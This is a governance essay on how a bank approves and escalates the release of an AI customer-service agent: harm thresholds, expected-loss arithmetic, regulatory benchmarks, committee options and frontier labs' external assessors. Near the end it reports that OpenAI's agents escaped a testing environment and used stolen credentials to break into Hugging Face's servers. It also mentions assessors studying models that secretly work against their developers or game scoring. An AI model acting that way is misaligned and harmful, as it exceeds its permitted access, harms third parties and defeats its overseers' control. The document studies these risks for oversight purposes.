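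Every condition needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The simplest consequence is that the approval expires and the agent stops unless somebody renews the approval. Without a consequence, a condition such as "improve fraud testing in the new year" may remain open for years. A long list of conditions is also a warning sign. If a release depends on five independent conditions and the bank has a 90% chance of meeting each, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five.

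Conditions are safer when they don't change the tested version. The bank ran only 25 of the 300 tests its criteria called for on cards that the fraud team had frozen. The phone system could ask for an account number and send callers with frozen cards to staff before the agent answers. Engineers could also change the agent's instructions to forbid unfreezing those cards, but that would create a new version.

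The same record should include any objections, with the objector's reasons and the sponsor's reply. A sponsor who has to answer an objection in writing will usually think harder about it, and people who investigate a later failure can see what the sponsor knew. Some staff may object routinely to protect themselves, so the bank should ask each objector what evidence would change their mind.

For version 2.3, the sign-off might read:

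> I approve the release of version 2.3 of the customer-service agent for up to 2,000 conversations a month. This approval ends on 28 February unless I renew it in writing. Seven departments agreed the pass criteria on 2 October, before testing began, and nobody has changed them. The testers recorded no serious failure in 3,750 runs. At 95% confidence, and allowing for failures the grader missed, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or two customers a month under this cap. Version 2.2 had two failures, and the pack gives their causes and fixes. The agent fell short of our criteria in tests on cards frozen by the fraud team, so the phone system will send those callers to staff. Nobody tested calls from other companies' software, so the network team will block them before launch. The model risk unit supports release on these conditions. One tester objects that the agent sounds too sure of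 itself when it explains why a refund is late. I am going ahead because two staff from outside the team that built the agent will read every conversation, and I will meet the tester on 15 January to go through what those staff find. The duty manager may switch the agent off at any time without asking me. I accept the remaining risk to customers and am accountable for it.

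## Setting escalation thresholds by harm to third parties

When the head of customer service signed off on version 2.3, she accepted a risk that falls mostly on other people. An escalation threshold sets how much of that risk she may accept on her own. Above that level, the executive risk committee must decide.

The risk tier already sends some cases to the committee, but the bank assigns the tier before testing. An escalation threshold also uses the test results, so it can catch a release placed in too low a tier or one with an unexpected fault.

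### Who and what to count

A third party is anyone outside the bank whom the agent can affect. This obviously includes callers. It also includes an account holder whom a caller impersonates, even if she has never spoken to the agent, and a landlord who banks elsewhere, if the agent freezes a tenant's card on the day the rent is due.

Official definitions are often narrower. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how to count the people affected. Firms count clients who could not use the service or who suffered harm. They count other people only if the client's contract explicitly covers them, so the landlord would not be counted.

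The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) contains similar UK rules, which take effect on 18 March 2027. "Third party" there means a firm's supplier. Some firms told the FCA that they would struggle to assess harm further down the chain, and the FCA dropped indirect effects from its list of example factors. That is reasonable for a report due within 24 hours, but a team preparing a release has weeks to work out who else could be harmed.

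Five kinds of harm matter at the bank, and each needs its own measure.

| Harm | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A thief empties a customer's savings | Loss before compensation, and days until repayment |
| Data | The agent reads an address to a stranger | Number of people exposed, and what the recipient could do with the data |
| Access to a service | The agent freezes the wrong card | Hours without the card, and whether the customer has another way to pay |
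| Unfair treatment | The agent refuses valid refunds more often to some groups | Failure rate for each group |
| Physical injury | A violent former partner finds a customer's new home | Whether any realistic sequence of events leads to injury |

Data loss can cause harm before a thief uses the data. DORA's rules list four kinds of data loss: people cannot access the data, they cannot trust its source, someone alters it without authority, or it reaches the wrong person. A wrongful change to a phone number is an unauthorized alteration, so it is already a harm even if the bank reverses it before any money moves.

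Unfair treatment needs to be measured separately because averages don't show it. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 200 refunds a month, and half of those refusals fall on the 5% of callers who have a speech impairment. Those callers are then 19 times as likely as others to be wrongly refused a refund, but the total loss is the same as if the refusals were spread evenly.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, took enforcement action over gas safety even though the average risk was low. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, a risk that many would ignore. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, in much greater danger.

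### Severity, numbers, reversibility and notice

For each harm, the bank needs to know how badly it would affect one person, how many people it could affect, whether the bank could undo it, and whether the victim would notice.

*Building operational resilience*, a 2021 policy statement from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on keeping financial services running, defines the worst level of harm, *intolerable harm*, as harm from which consumers cannot easily recover. For example, a firm may be unable to restore a client's correct financial position or to put right serious non-financial effects. The FCA distinguishes this from ordinary harm and inconvenience, which a firm should be able to remedy so that clients feel no ill effects in the medium or long term.

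The definition sensibly combines severity with reversibility, but it leaves firms to decide which cases qualify. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm and Intolerable Harm* (2025) lists signs for firms in the Lloyd's of London insurance market to look for, including a risk to life, an irreversible loss, and a life-changing effect on someone's living or trading circumstances. A bank could apply any of these to a fault found in testing. Other signs on the list, such as growing media attention and customers going to court, appear only after the damage is done, so they are no use before release.

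The same failure can also be minor for one person and severe for another. A wrongly refused £60 refund annoys most customers, but a customer with £10 left until payday may go without food. If 5% of those affected are in that position, 200 wrongful refusals would leave about ten people in serious difficulty. The bank should estimate that number separately or let such callers get a decision from staff the same day.

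An agent's error can harm more people when victims are slow to notice it. A customer with a frozen card finds out at the till and rings the bank, but one whose phone number the agent has changed for an impostor may not find out for six weeks. If the agent makes 20 such changes a month, it could harm 30 people before the first one complains. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommended tracking the time a firm needs to detect, contain and reverse an agent's errors. That time should inform the escalation threshold as well as the monitoring plans.

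### Calculating expected harm

For harms that have a price, the bank can estimate a monthly total:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × loss per failure

*Uses* means conversations a month at the full planned volume, which is 200,000 here. If the bank used the pilot's 2,000 instead, a sponsor could avoid the committee by raising the cap a little at a time. A bank whose calls double in December should also calculate December's figure. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, its handbook chapter on disruption, tells firms to allow for changes in demand during the day and the year.

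The failure rate and the number of uses have to cover the same kind of call. If the testers ran only calls about contact details, the bank should multiply the rate by the number of calls of that kind.

*Loss per failure* is what the victim loses before any compensation. Incident rules often use a different measure. DORA's measure of economic impact, for example, adds up the firm's own costs, including the compensation it pays, so a customer who never claims adds nothing. A threshold based on that measure would make an agent look safer if its victims were less likely to claim.

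The bank should use the upper bound as the failure rate. If it used the rate that testers observed, every fault that never appeared in testing would have an expected harm of zero, whether they had run 30 tests or 30,000. Suppose each wrongful change of contact details costs a customer £4,000. If 30 runs produced no failures, the upper bound would imply losses of up to £76 million a month. That figure would fall to £800,000 after 3,000 runs without a failure and to £80,000 after 30,000, so a sponsor who wants a lower figure can pay for more tests.

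Because the real rate may be lower, the committee will spend some of its time on harms that would never have happened. Using the observed rate would instead lead it to miss some harms that do reach customers.

Adding separate upper bounds can exaggerate the risk. Suppose the testers looked for ten severe faults and saw none of them in the same 30,000 runs. Each fault could still occur up to 20 times a month, and adding those bounds gives 200 severe failures. But no run contained any of the ten faults, so the upper bound for all ten together is also 20. The bank should group faults of similar severity before testing and calculate one bound for each group.

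### Two faults in 30,000 runs

Suppose the bank wants to restore the agent's contact-details tool and runs 30,000 tests. The agent never changes contact details for the wrong person, but in 30 tests it refuses a refund it should have paid. The observed rate of wrongful refusals is 0.1%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.136%.

The bank compares two possible thresholds:

- *Total loss*: escalate if a fault could cost third parties more than £100,000 a month.
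- *Severe harm to one person*: escalate if the upper bound allows at least one person a month to suffer severe harm that the bank could not fully undo.

| | Contact details changed for the wrong person | Valid refund refused |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 30,000 runs | 0 | 30 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.01% | 0.136% |
| Failures this allows a month | 20 | 271 |
| Assumed loss per failure | £4,000 | £60 |
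| Possible loss a month | £80,000 | £16,000 |
| Crosses the limit on total loss? | No | No |
| Crosses the limit on severe harm? | Yes | No |

A bank that used only the limit on total loss would leave both faults to the head of customer service, because even their combined loss of £96,000 is below that limit. Under the limit on severe harm, the contact-details fault goes to the committee because up to 20 people a month could lose control of their accounts, which the bank could not fully undo. The committee would see this version of the agent anyway because it is in the high tier. But if someone had put it in the medium tier by mistake, only the limit on severe harm would have caught the error.

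The total also depends on the assumed loss. If wrongful changes cost customers £5,100 each instead of £4,000, the same test results would give a total of £102,000 and cross the limit. A sponsor who wanted to keep the case could argue for £4,000, and few people at the bank would know enough about fraud losses to object. Someone outside the sponsor's department should set the figure before testing.

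The formula gives an average loss of £4,000 whether twenty customers each lose £4,000 or the bank stops 19 of the 20 thefts and one customer loses £80,000, perhaps the deposit on a house.

The period over which losses are counted matters too. If nobody would notice wrongful changes for six weeks, losses could reach £120,000 before the bank switched off the tool, which is above the £100,000 limit although the monthly figure is not. The bank could apply the limit to losses over a month or over the time it would take to notice and stop the fault, whichever is longer.

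The limit on severe harm has a different weakness. Testing can hardly ever show that an agent meets it. To show that fewer than one person a month would suffer severe harm, the bank would need about 600,000 test runs with no severe harm, which is as many calls as its customers make in three months. In practice, the bank would have to escalate any agent that handles 200,000 conversations a month and could do severe harm. As with the risk tier, the sponsor could avoid escalation by narrowing what the agent can do.

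A total-loss limit is still useful for common, modest harms. If the wrongful refusals cost £400 each instead of £60, the possible loss would be about £108,000 a month. Nobody would suffer severely, but the committee should still know about a loss of that size.

### Published thresholds

No official text sets a threshold for when a higher body should decide whether to release a customer-service agent. But several set thresholds for related decisions, and a bank can borrow from them.

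| Text | Threshold | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | A critical service is affected, and either an intruder may have caused data losses or at least two other criteria are met | Reporting incidents |
| FCA resilience and reporting rules | Intolerable harm to consumers; no number | Planning for disruption and reporting incidents |
| FCA Consumer Duty | Foreseeable harm to retail customers; no number | A firm's conduct, including releases |
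| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Reporting serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Frontier developers' risk assessments |
| HSE framework | A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public | Regulating dangerous activities |

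#### Counting customers under DORA

DORA has the most detailed numerical thresholds. An incident meets the criterion for clients if it affects more than 10% of the service's users or more than 100,000 people. Other criteria include a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and costs to the firm of more than €100,000. Meeting only one of these criteria is not enough.

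Twenty account takeovers a month would fall far below the threshold for the number of clients affected. They might still count as a major incident, because the rules combine repeated incidents if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria. Over six months, compensation for 120 victims could reach £480,000, well above the cost threshold. Another criterion would also have to be met, but either press coverage or repeated complaints from different customers would be enough.

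An incident also counts as major, regardless of how many clients it affects, if it affects a critical service and involves successful malicious access to a firm's systems that may lead to data losses. It is debatable whether this covers an impostor who simply talks an agent into handing over an account.

#### Harm to a single client

UK banks must set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption that an important service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. The FCA's *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021* (2021) defines intolerable harm as harm to "any one or more of the firm's clients", so one client is enough. That wording supports the bank's limit on severe harm to one person.

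But firms measure impact tolerance mainly in time, because the FCA had interrupted services in mind. The bank might decide that customers could manage without telephone banking for a day. An AI agent could answer every call promptly and still send a few customers' security codes to thieves. That would cause no outage, so the bank has to count the customers harmed as well as the hours of lost service.

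The Consumer Duty applies more directly to a release. One of its rules, quoted by the law firm Browne Jacobson, is that a firm "must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers". Harm from a fault in the test results is clearly foreseeable, and so is harm from a hazard that the team listed but never tested. But nearly any service carries some foreseeable harm, so the bank still has to judge what it could reasonably have avoided. The rule also doesn't cover the landlord, because it protects only retail customers.

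#### Serious incidents and catastrophes

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The bank's agent is not high-risk, so the requirement would not apply to it. The Act's definition of a serious incident is still a useful checklist because it includes harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights, which a limit in pounds would miss. The definition does not mention financial loss, although a stolen savings balance might count as serious harm to property.

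The harm thresholds in state laws on frontier models are much too high for a bank. At £4,000 per account, the agent would have to let thieves into roughly 190,000 accounts in one incident to cause $1 billion in damage. The thresholds are also partly political choices. In the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, later amended, New York's legislature chose 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, about twice California's figure.

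#### Tolerable risk of death

HSE's framework treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as generally unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, HSE usually asks for no further action unless a reasonably practicable improvement exists. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE also proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. In June 2025, HSE wrote that it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

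The bank cannot reuse these figures directly. If it has a million customers, 20 takeovers a month would give each customer a risk of about 1 in 4,200 a year. That is more than twice HSE's limit for the public, but HSE's limit is for the risk of death, not of losing control of an account. HSE also calls the figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and restricts the figure for 50 deaths to major industrial installations. The bank would do better to copy the structure. It could set one level above which the committee must decide, a lower level below which the sponsor may sign, and a middle range in which she must show that further protection would cost too much for what it achieved.

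### Using incident thresholds before release

DORA's criteria, the FCA's reporting rules and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident all concern events that have already occurred. The FCA says that firms need not report potential events or near misses under its new rules. Before release there are only potential events, so a bank that copies an incident threshold has to replace the number of people harmed with the number its tests have not ruled out harming.

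Some criteria must be dropped because a new agent has no press coverage or complaints, and nobody can yet say how long a fault lasted. DORA's rule that an incident must usually meet at least two criteria is too lenient when several are unavailable, so the bank should escalate when a release meets any one of the remaining criteria.

The threshold should also be lower for new systems, because refusing one costs much less than withdrawing a system that customers rely on. HSE makes the same distinction in land-use planning. It generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It does so partly because refusing permission is cheap compared with making an existing site safer.

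During the FCA's earlier consultation, one respondent argued that a limit set at the point of intolerable harm came too late to prevent that harm. The FCA kept the limit there, but expects firms to build enough resilience to stay within it. A release threshold can leave a margin below that point. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes "buffer thresholds", which developers set low so that they act before reaching the level that worries them most. If £100,000 a month is the most the bank would accept, it might escalate at £50,000. The contact-details fault would then have triggered escalation even without the limit on severe harm.

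### Numbers or rules

Regulators and firms disagree about whether such thresholds should be numerical. About 43% of the 65 respondents to the FCA's question about its reporting thresholds disagreed with its proposals. Some asked for numbers, saying that words like "intolerable" would lead firms to report different things. Others wanted more freedom to use their judgement.

The FCA rejected numerical thresholds because one set would have to suit firms of very different sizes and kinds. AIUC, which has its own standard for AI agents, also advised the Financial Stability Board to avoid universal numerical thresholds and to name factors such as reversibility, autonomy and effects on customers. These are good arguments against using one number for every firm, but they don't apply to a number that a bank chooses for itself. The FCA lets firms set their own internal thresholds, including numerical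 ones, as long as they don't use them to justify leaving out incidents that its rules cover.

Disagreements are easier to settle when a bank sets its own numerical threshold. The UK government's 2023 document recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a system had crossed them. A threshold of "£100,000 a month" meets that standard far better than "significant customer harm", provided the bank has decided in advance how much loss to count for each failure.

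Rare disasters are harder to express this way, because nobody has a reliable failure rate to put into the formula. The same document links thresholds to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or fraud. The bank's equivalent would be a rule that the committee must review any agent that can change where security codes are sent. Testers can check in an afternoon whether an agent has this ability, and a sponsor cannot avoid the review by choosing a convenient estimate.

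A *capability trigger* like this applies equally to an agent that fails once in a billion calls and one that fails every day, so engineers who make the agent safer get no credit for it. It also misses an agent that has harmless tools but constantly makes small mistakes.

A defined trigger also won't catch every danger. The UK government expected that no set of tests would detect all identified risks reliably enough, and suggested that developers also consider surprising observations and expert forecasts. Public opinion can matter too. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and the government normally required licences only for much more dangerous activities, but it introduced them after a public consultation. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that society expects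 from organisations that take young people on these trips and similar activities.

The bank can use numbers where it can measure the failure rate and the loss, and rules where it cannot. Its policy might send a release to the committee if any of these is true:

- Losses to third parties could exceed £50,000 a month, using the upper bound.
- At least one person a month could suffer severe harm that the bank could not fully undo.
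- The agent can change where security codes go, or can reveal where someone lives.
- One group of customers is at least twice as likely as the others to suffer a failure, and the difference is too large to be chance.
- A tester or reviewer can describe a realistic way for the agent to cause physical injury, even if it never happened in testing.

The third and fifth items don't require a failure rate, so the team can apply them before testing starts. The bank should check once a year how many cases went to the committee under each item. An item that never leads to escalation may be too lenient, and one that leads to escalation for every release provides little information.

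### Benefits to other customers

A sponsor may object that the bank is counting the agent's harms but not its benefits. Suppose the agent saves each of its 200,000 callers ten minutes on hold, and each caller values that time at £2. The benefit would be £400,000 a month, five times the possible loss from wrongful changes of contact details.

HSE describes three ways of deciding such cases. The first compares total benefits with total costs, which would favour the agent. It uses money and effort well but sets no limit on what one person may have to suffer for everyone else's convenience. The second gives every individual a right to a set level of protection. This protects the 20 victims, but it can lead a firm to plan around unrealistic worst cases at great expense. The third requires the best available safeguards whatever the circumstances, which could mean spending heavily to prevent trivial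 harm.

HSE combines all three. Above its upper limit, HSE does not normally let benefits justify a risk, although it allows for exceptional reasons. Below the limit, benefits can justify a risk, and HSE may require safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The bank's two thresholds fit this approach well. Benefits to other callers could reasonably outweigh wrongly refused refunds, which the bank can pay later with an apology. Shorter hold times for other customers are much harder to accept as a reason for letting a thief into one customer's savings.

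A comparison with the existing service is more persuasive. If staff change contact details for the wrong person 30 times a month, and the agent would do so at most 20 times, the agent would reduce the same harm to the same group. The bank would need to measure its staff's errors as carefully as the agent's. It should also check whether different customers would be harmed, since the agent might protect most customers better but fail those whose voices or stories it handles badly.

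The time saved and the comparison with staff should not affect whether the case goes to the committee, because only harm should count towards the threshold. If the head of customer service could subtract benefits from the harm first, she could avoid referring almost any case by estimating the benefits generously. She can include both arguments in her submission to the committee.

The people at risk should also have some say in where the thresholds are set. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. His 1986 report led HSE to write its guidance on tolerable nuclear risk. The UK government similarly suggested that AI developers consult outsiders, since they bear much of the harm and receive much of the benefit. The bank could show its draft thresholds to a debt charity, a domestic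 abuse charity and a group of its own customers. The domestic abuse charity would probably see that £4,000 doesn't reflect the harm that disclosing someone's address could cause.

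## Deciding an escalated case

The invented bank's executive risk committee has to decide whether to release the agent with its contact-details tool restored. The agent's 30,000 tests do not rule out up to 20 wrongful changes a month, which is too many for the sponsor to accept alone.

### Who can sit above the sponsor

A committee of senior executives is well placed to decide an escalated case because its members know the business and can meet at short notice, but they may share the sponsor's interest in launching, since the money the agent saves improves the whole bank's results. The sponsor should present the case but not vote on it.

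The board of directors is further removed from the launch. In 2025, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY required large US bank holding companies to have a board risk committee that met at least quarterly, with an independent chair and at least one member experienced in managing risk at a large, complex firm. The rule did not require any knowledge of AI, and a sponsor who just missed a meeting could wait three months for the next.

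A board is better suited to setting limits that apply to every release. The Financial Stability Board suggests that boards could prohibit some uses outright, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. The executive committee could not then approve such a use, however good the test results.

An outside assessor has no stake in the launch but usually only advises. A regulator can impose its decision by law, but bank supervisors do not normally approve individual AI releases. The bank can discuss the agent with its supervisor but must still make the decision itself.

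### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | At the bank | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The harm is severe and nobody knows how to reduce it | Staff go on changing contact details | The sponsor resubmits the same system with small changes |
| Narrow the permissions | One power causes most of the harm | Remove the tool, or make it wait for a person's approval | Another tool offers a route to the same harm |
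| Require more tests | A new result could change the decision | Run up to 600,000 tests | The committee uses tests to put off deciding |
| Allow a limited pilot | Staff would notice harm quickly and could undo it | Cap the agent at 2,000 conversations a month | Real customers bear the risk |
| Accept the risk, with reasons | Further protection would cost far more than it achieved | Release the agent as it is | Later sponsors cite the case as a precedent |

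More tests would not settle the committee's main doubt, which is whether simulated impostors resemble real ones. They can still be the most tempting option, because nobody has to refuse the sponsor. Bringing the upper bound down to one wrongful change a month would take 600,000 clean runs. At the prices in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, those runs would cost about $2,300 to $206,000, plus the cost of the simulated customer and the grading.

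A pilot of 2,000 conversations would cut the possible wrongful changes from 20 a month to 0.2. It is still a poor choice here, because victims might not notice for six weeks. If the committee allows a pilot anyway, only it should be able to raise the cap on conversations.

Anyone who accepts a risk should write down what would end that acceptance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". If the risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The bank's committee might state that its acceptance ends if attempted account takeovers double.

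Chief AI officers at US agencies can grant waivers, which are a riskier form of acceptance. An officer can revoke a waiver later, but an officer who waives a test may be accepting a risk that nobody has measured.

### What the body needs to see, and by when

The committee should start with the evidence pack's summary, the reviewer's opinion in its original wording, and the calculation of possible harm. It also needs the cost and likely effect of each of the five decisions. A sponsor who wants to launch will tend to present only two options, release or refusal, and the committee may not learn that three minutes of a colleague's time could prevent most of the harm.

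*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors of leading AI developers have access to models' internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's scope. A bank that rents its model can't provide the first two, but it can provide governance records and interviews, and an interview may reveal an objection that isn't in the pack. Anyone who objected should be able to speak to the committee without the sponsor in the room.

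The committee needs a deadline for its decision. The bank might allow ten working days, with the agent staying unreleased if the committee hasn't decided by then. If a missed deadline counted as approval, a sponsor would have an incentive to submit a long pack just before a holiday.

A minimum waiting period can also help. Anthropic now makes its staff wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research, according to a summary published with EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The bank could send committee members the pack at least three working days before they meet.

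### Release approval at frontier developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separates advice from decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release.

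This resembles the bank's arrangement, with the advisory group as reviewer and the leadership as sponsor. Its weakness is that the leadership can overrule the advice, so the arrangement relies heavily on the board committee using its power actively. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight. The group has long opposed OpenAI's restructuring, which is a reason for some caution about its judgement.

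Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires risk reports and provides for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research centre's analysis of an earlier version of the policy, explains that these reports cover both overall risk and *marginal risk*, which is roughly what the company adds to the risk that already exists. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, it needs a higher level of approval, from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

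An extra check makes sense there, because a company can nearly always argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. The bank's committee should be equally wary if the head of customer service defends the agent by saying that her staff make mistakes too.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The framework named several internal councils as examples of such bodies, so an outsider could not tell which one would decide a given case.

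These frameworks specify who may refuse a release but don't report how often anyone has refused one. A bank that copies one should also count its committee's refusals.

### Outside assessors in late 2026

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic first brought in six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

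Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reason for the arrangement. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Assessors can read that evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Most of the published terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

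| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
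| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring | Six weeks; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter, and Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish what a worried employee says in private, which may be the most important evidence of a bad decision. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

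Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This arrangement is good for release decisions because the people who can halt a model see all the evidence. It is much less useful to the public, who will learn nothing about any unreleased model that Transluce examines.

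Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of OpenAI's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept its promise, but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

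A narrow assessment can still find real faults, but a committee may read "the assessor found no problem" as a judgement on the whole system. The assessor should therefore list what it asked to see and what the company refused, as Transluce plans to do.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version start too late. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents harmed a third party during testing, so a committee that reviewed only releases would have had no case to decide. The bank should therefore also require its committee's approval for any test in which an agent could reach live accounts or the internet.

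Independence is still hard to arrange. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund these assessors and no standard for what they should see. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If the bank hires an assessor, the risk committee should make the choice and the payment, because an assessor who depends on the head of customer service for the next contract has a reason to please her.

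### Too many escalations, or too few

If the committee can decide six cases a month but receives eight, the backlog grows by two a month. After a year, 24 cases are waiting and a new one waits about four months for a decision. Members will then be tempted to approve cases quickly, and sponsors will be tempted to keep theirs out of the queue.

The committee can reduce its workload by approving a type of agent once, within stated limits. The Financial Stability Board describes banks that "certify" reusable agents within defined boundaries and record the permitted scope in their inventories. A second department could then use the same agent within those limits without a new hearing. A small certified agent may still become dangerous when connected to other agents, so the reviewer should check the combination.

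Too few escalations are harder to notice, because an empty agenda could also mean every release is safe. To check, the committee can review a random sample of the releases that sponsors approved alone. If five of 50 such releases should have come to the committee, a sample of ten has about a 69% chance of including at least one.

### A body that cannot judge the evidence

A committee of experienced bankers may not know that 3,000 repeats of 30 test scripts prove little, and might then approve whatever the most confident speaker recommends. The Financial Stability Board reports that some large financial groups send directors to master classes on AI, though partly to help them transform the business. Members might learn more by spending an hour trying to trick an agent before they judge it.

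The committee also depends on the experts below it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had "not disbanded" the team and that research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Specialists may well work better close to the engineers they advise, but if nobody below the committee assesses the risks as a whole, the committee has to combine the assessments itself, and it is usually the group least able to do so.

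### Staff who are afraid to object

If staff are too afraid to escalate a case, a higher body cannot decide it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, both sides had given accounts, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out.

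OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that communication about the dismissals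 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to remove critics. Either way, colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an assessor are safe. A written policy may not reassure them, even though the whistleblower organisation AIWI had in January called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

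California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of SB 53, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly.

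An outside assessor is not on that list of recipients, so an employee who took a concern only to METR probably could not rely on SB 53. The law also does little for a tester with a vague worry that a model might harm people one at a time.

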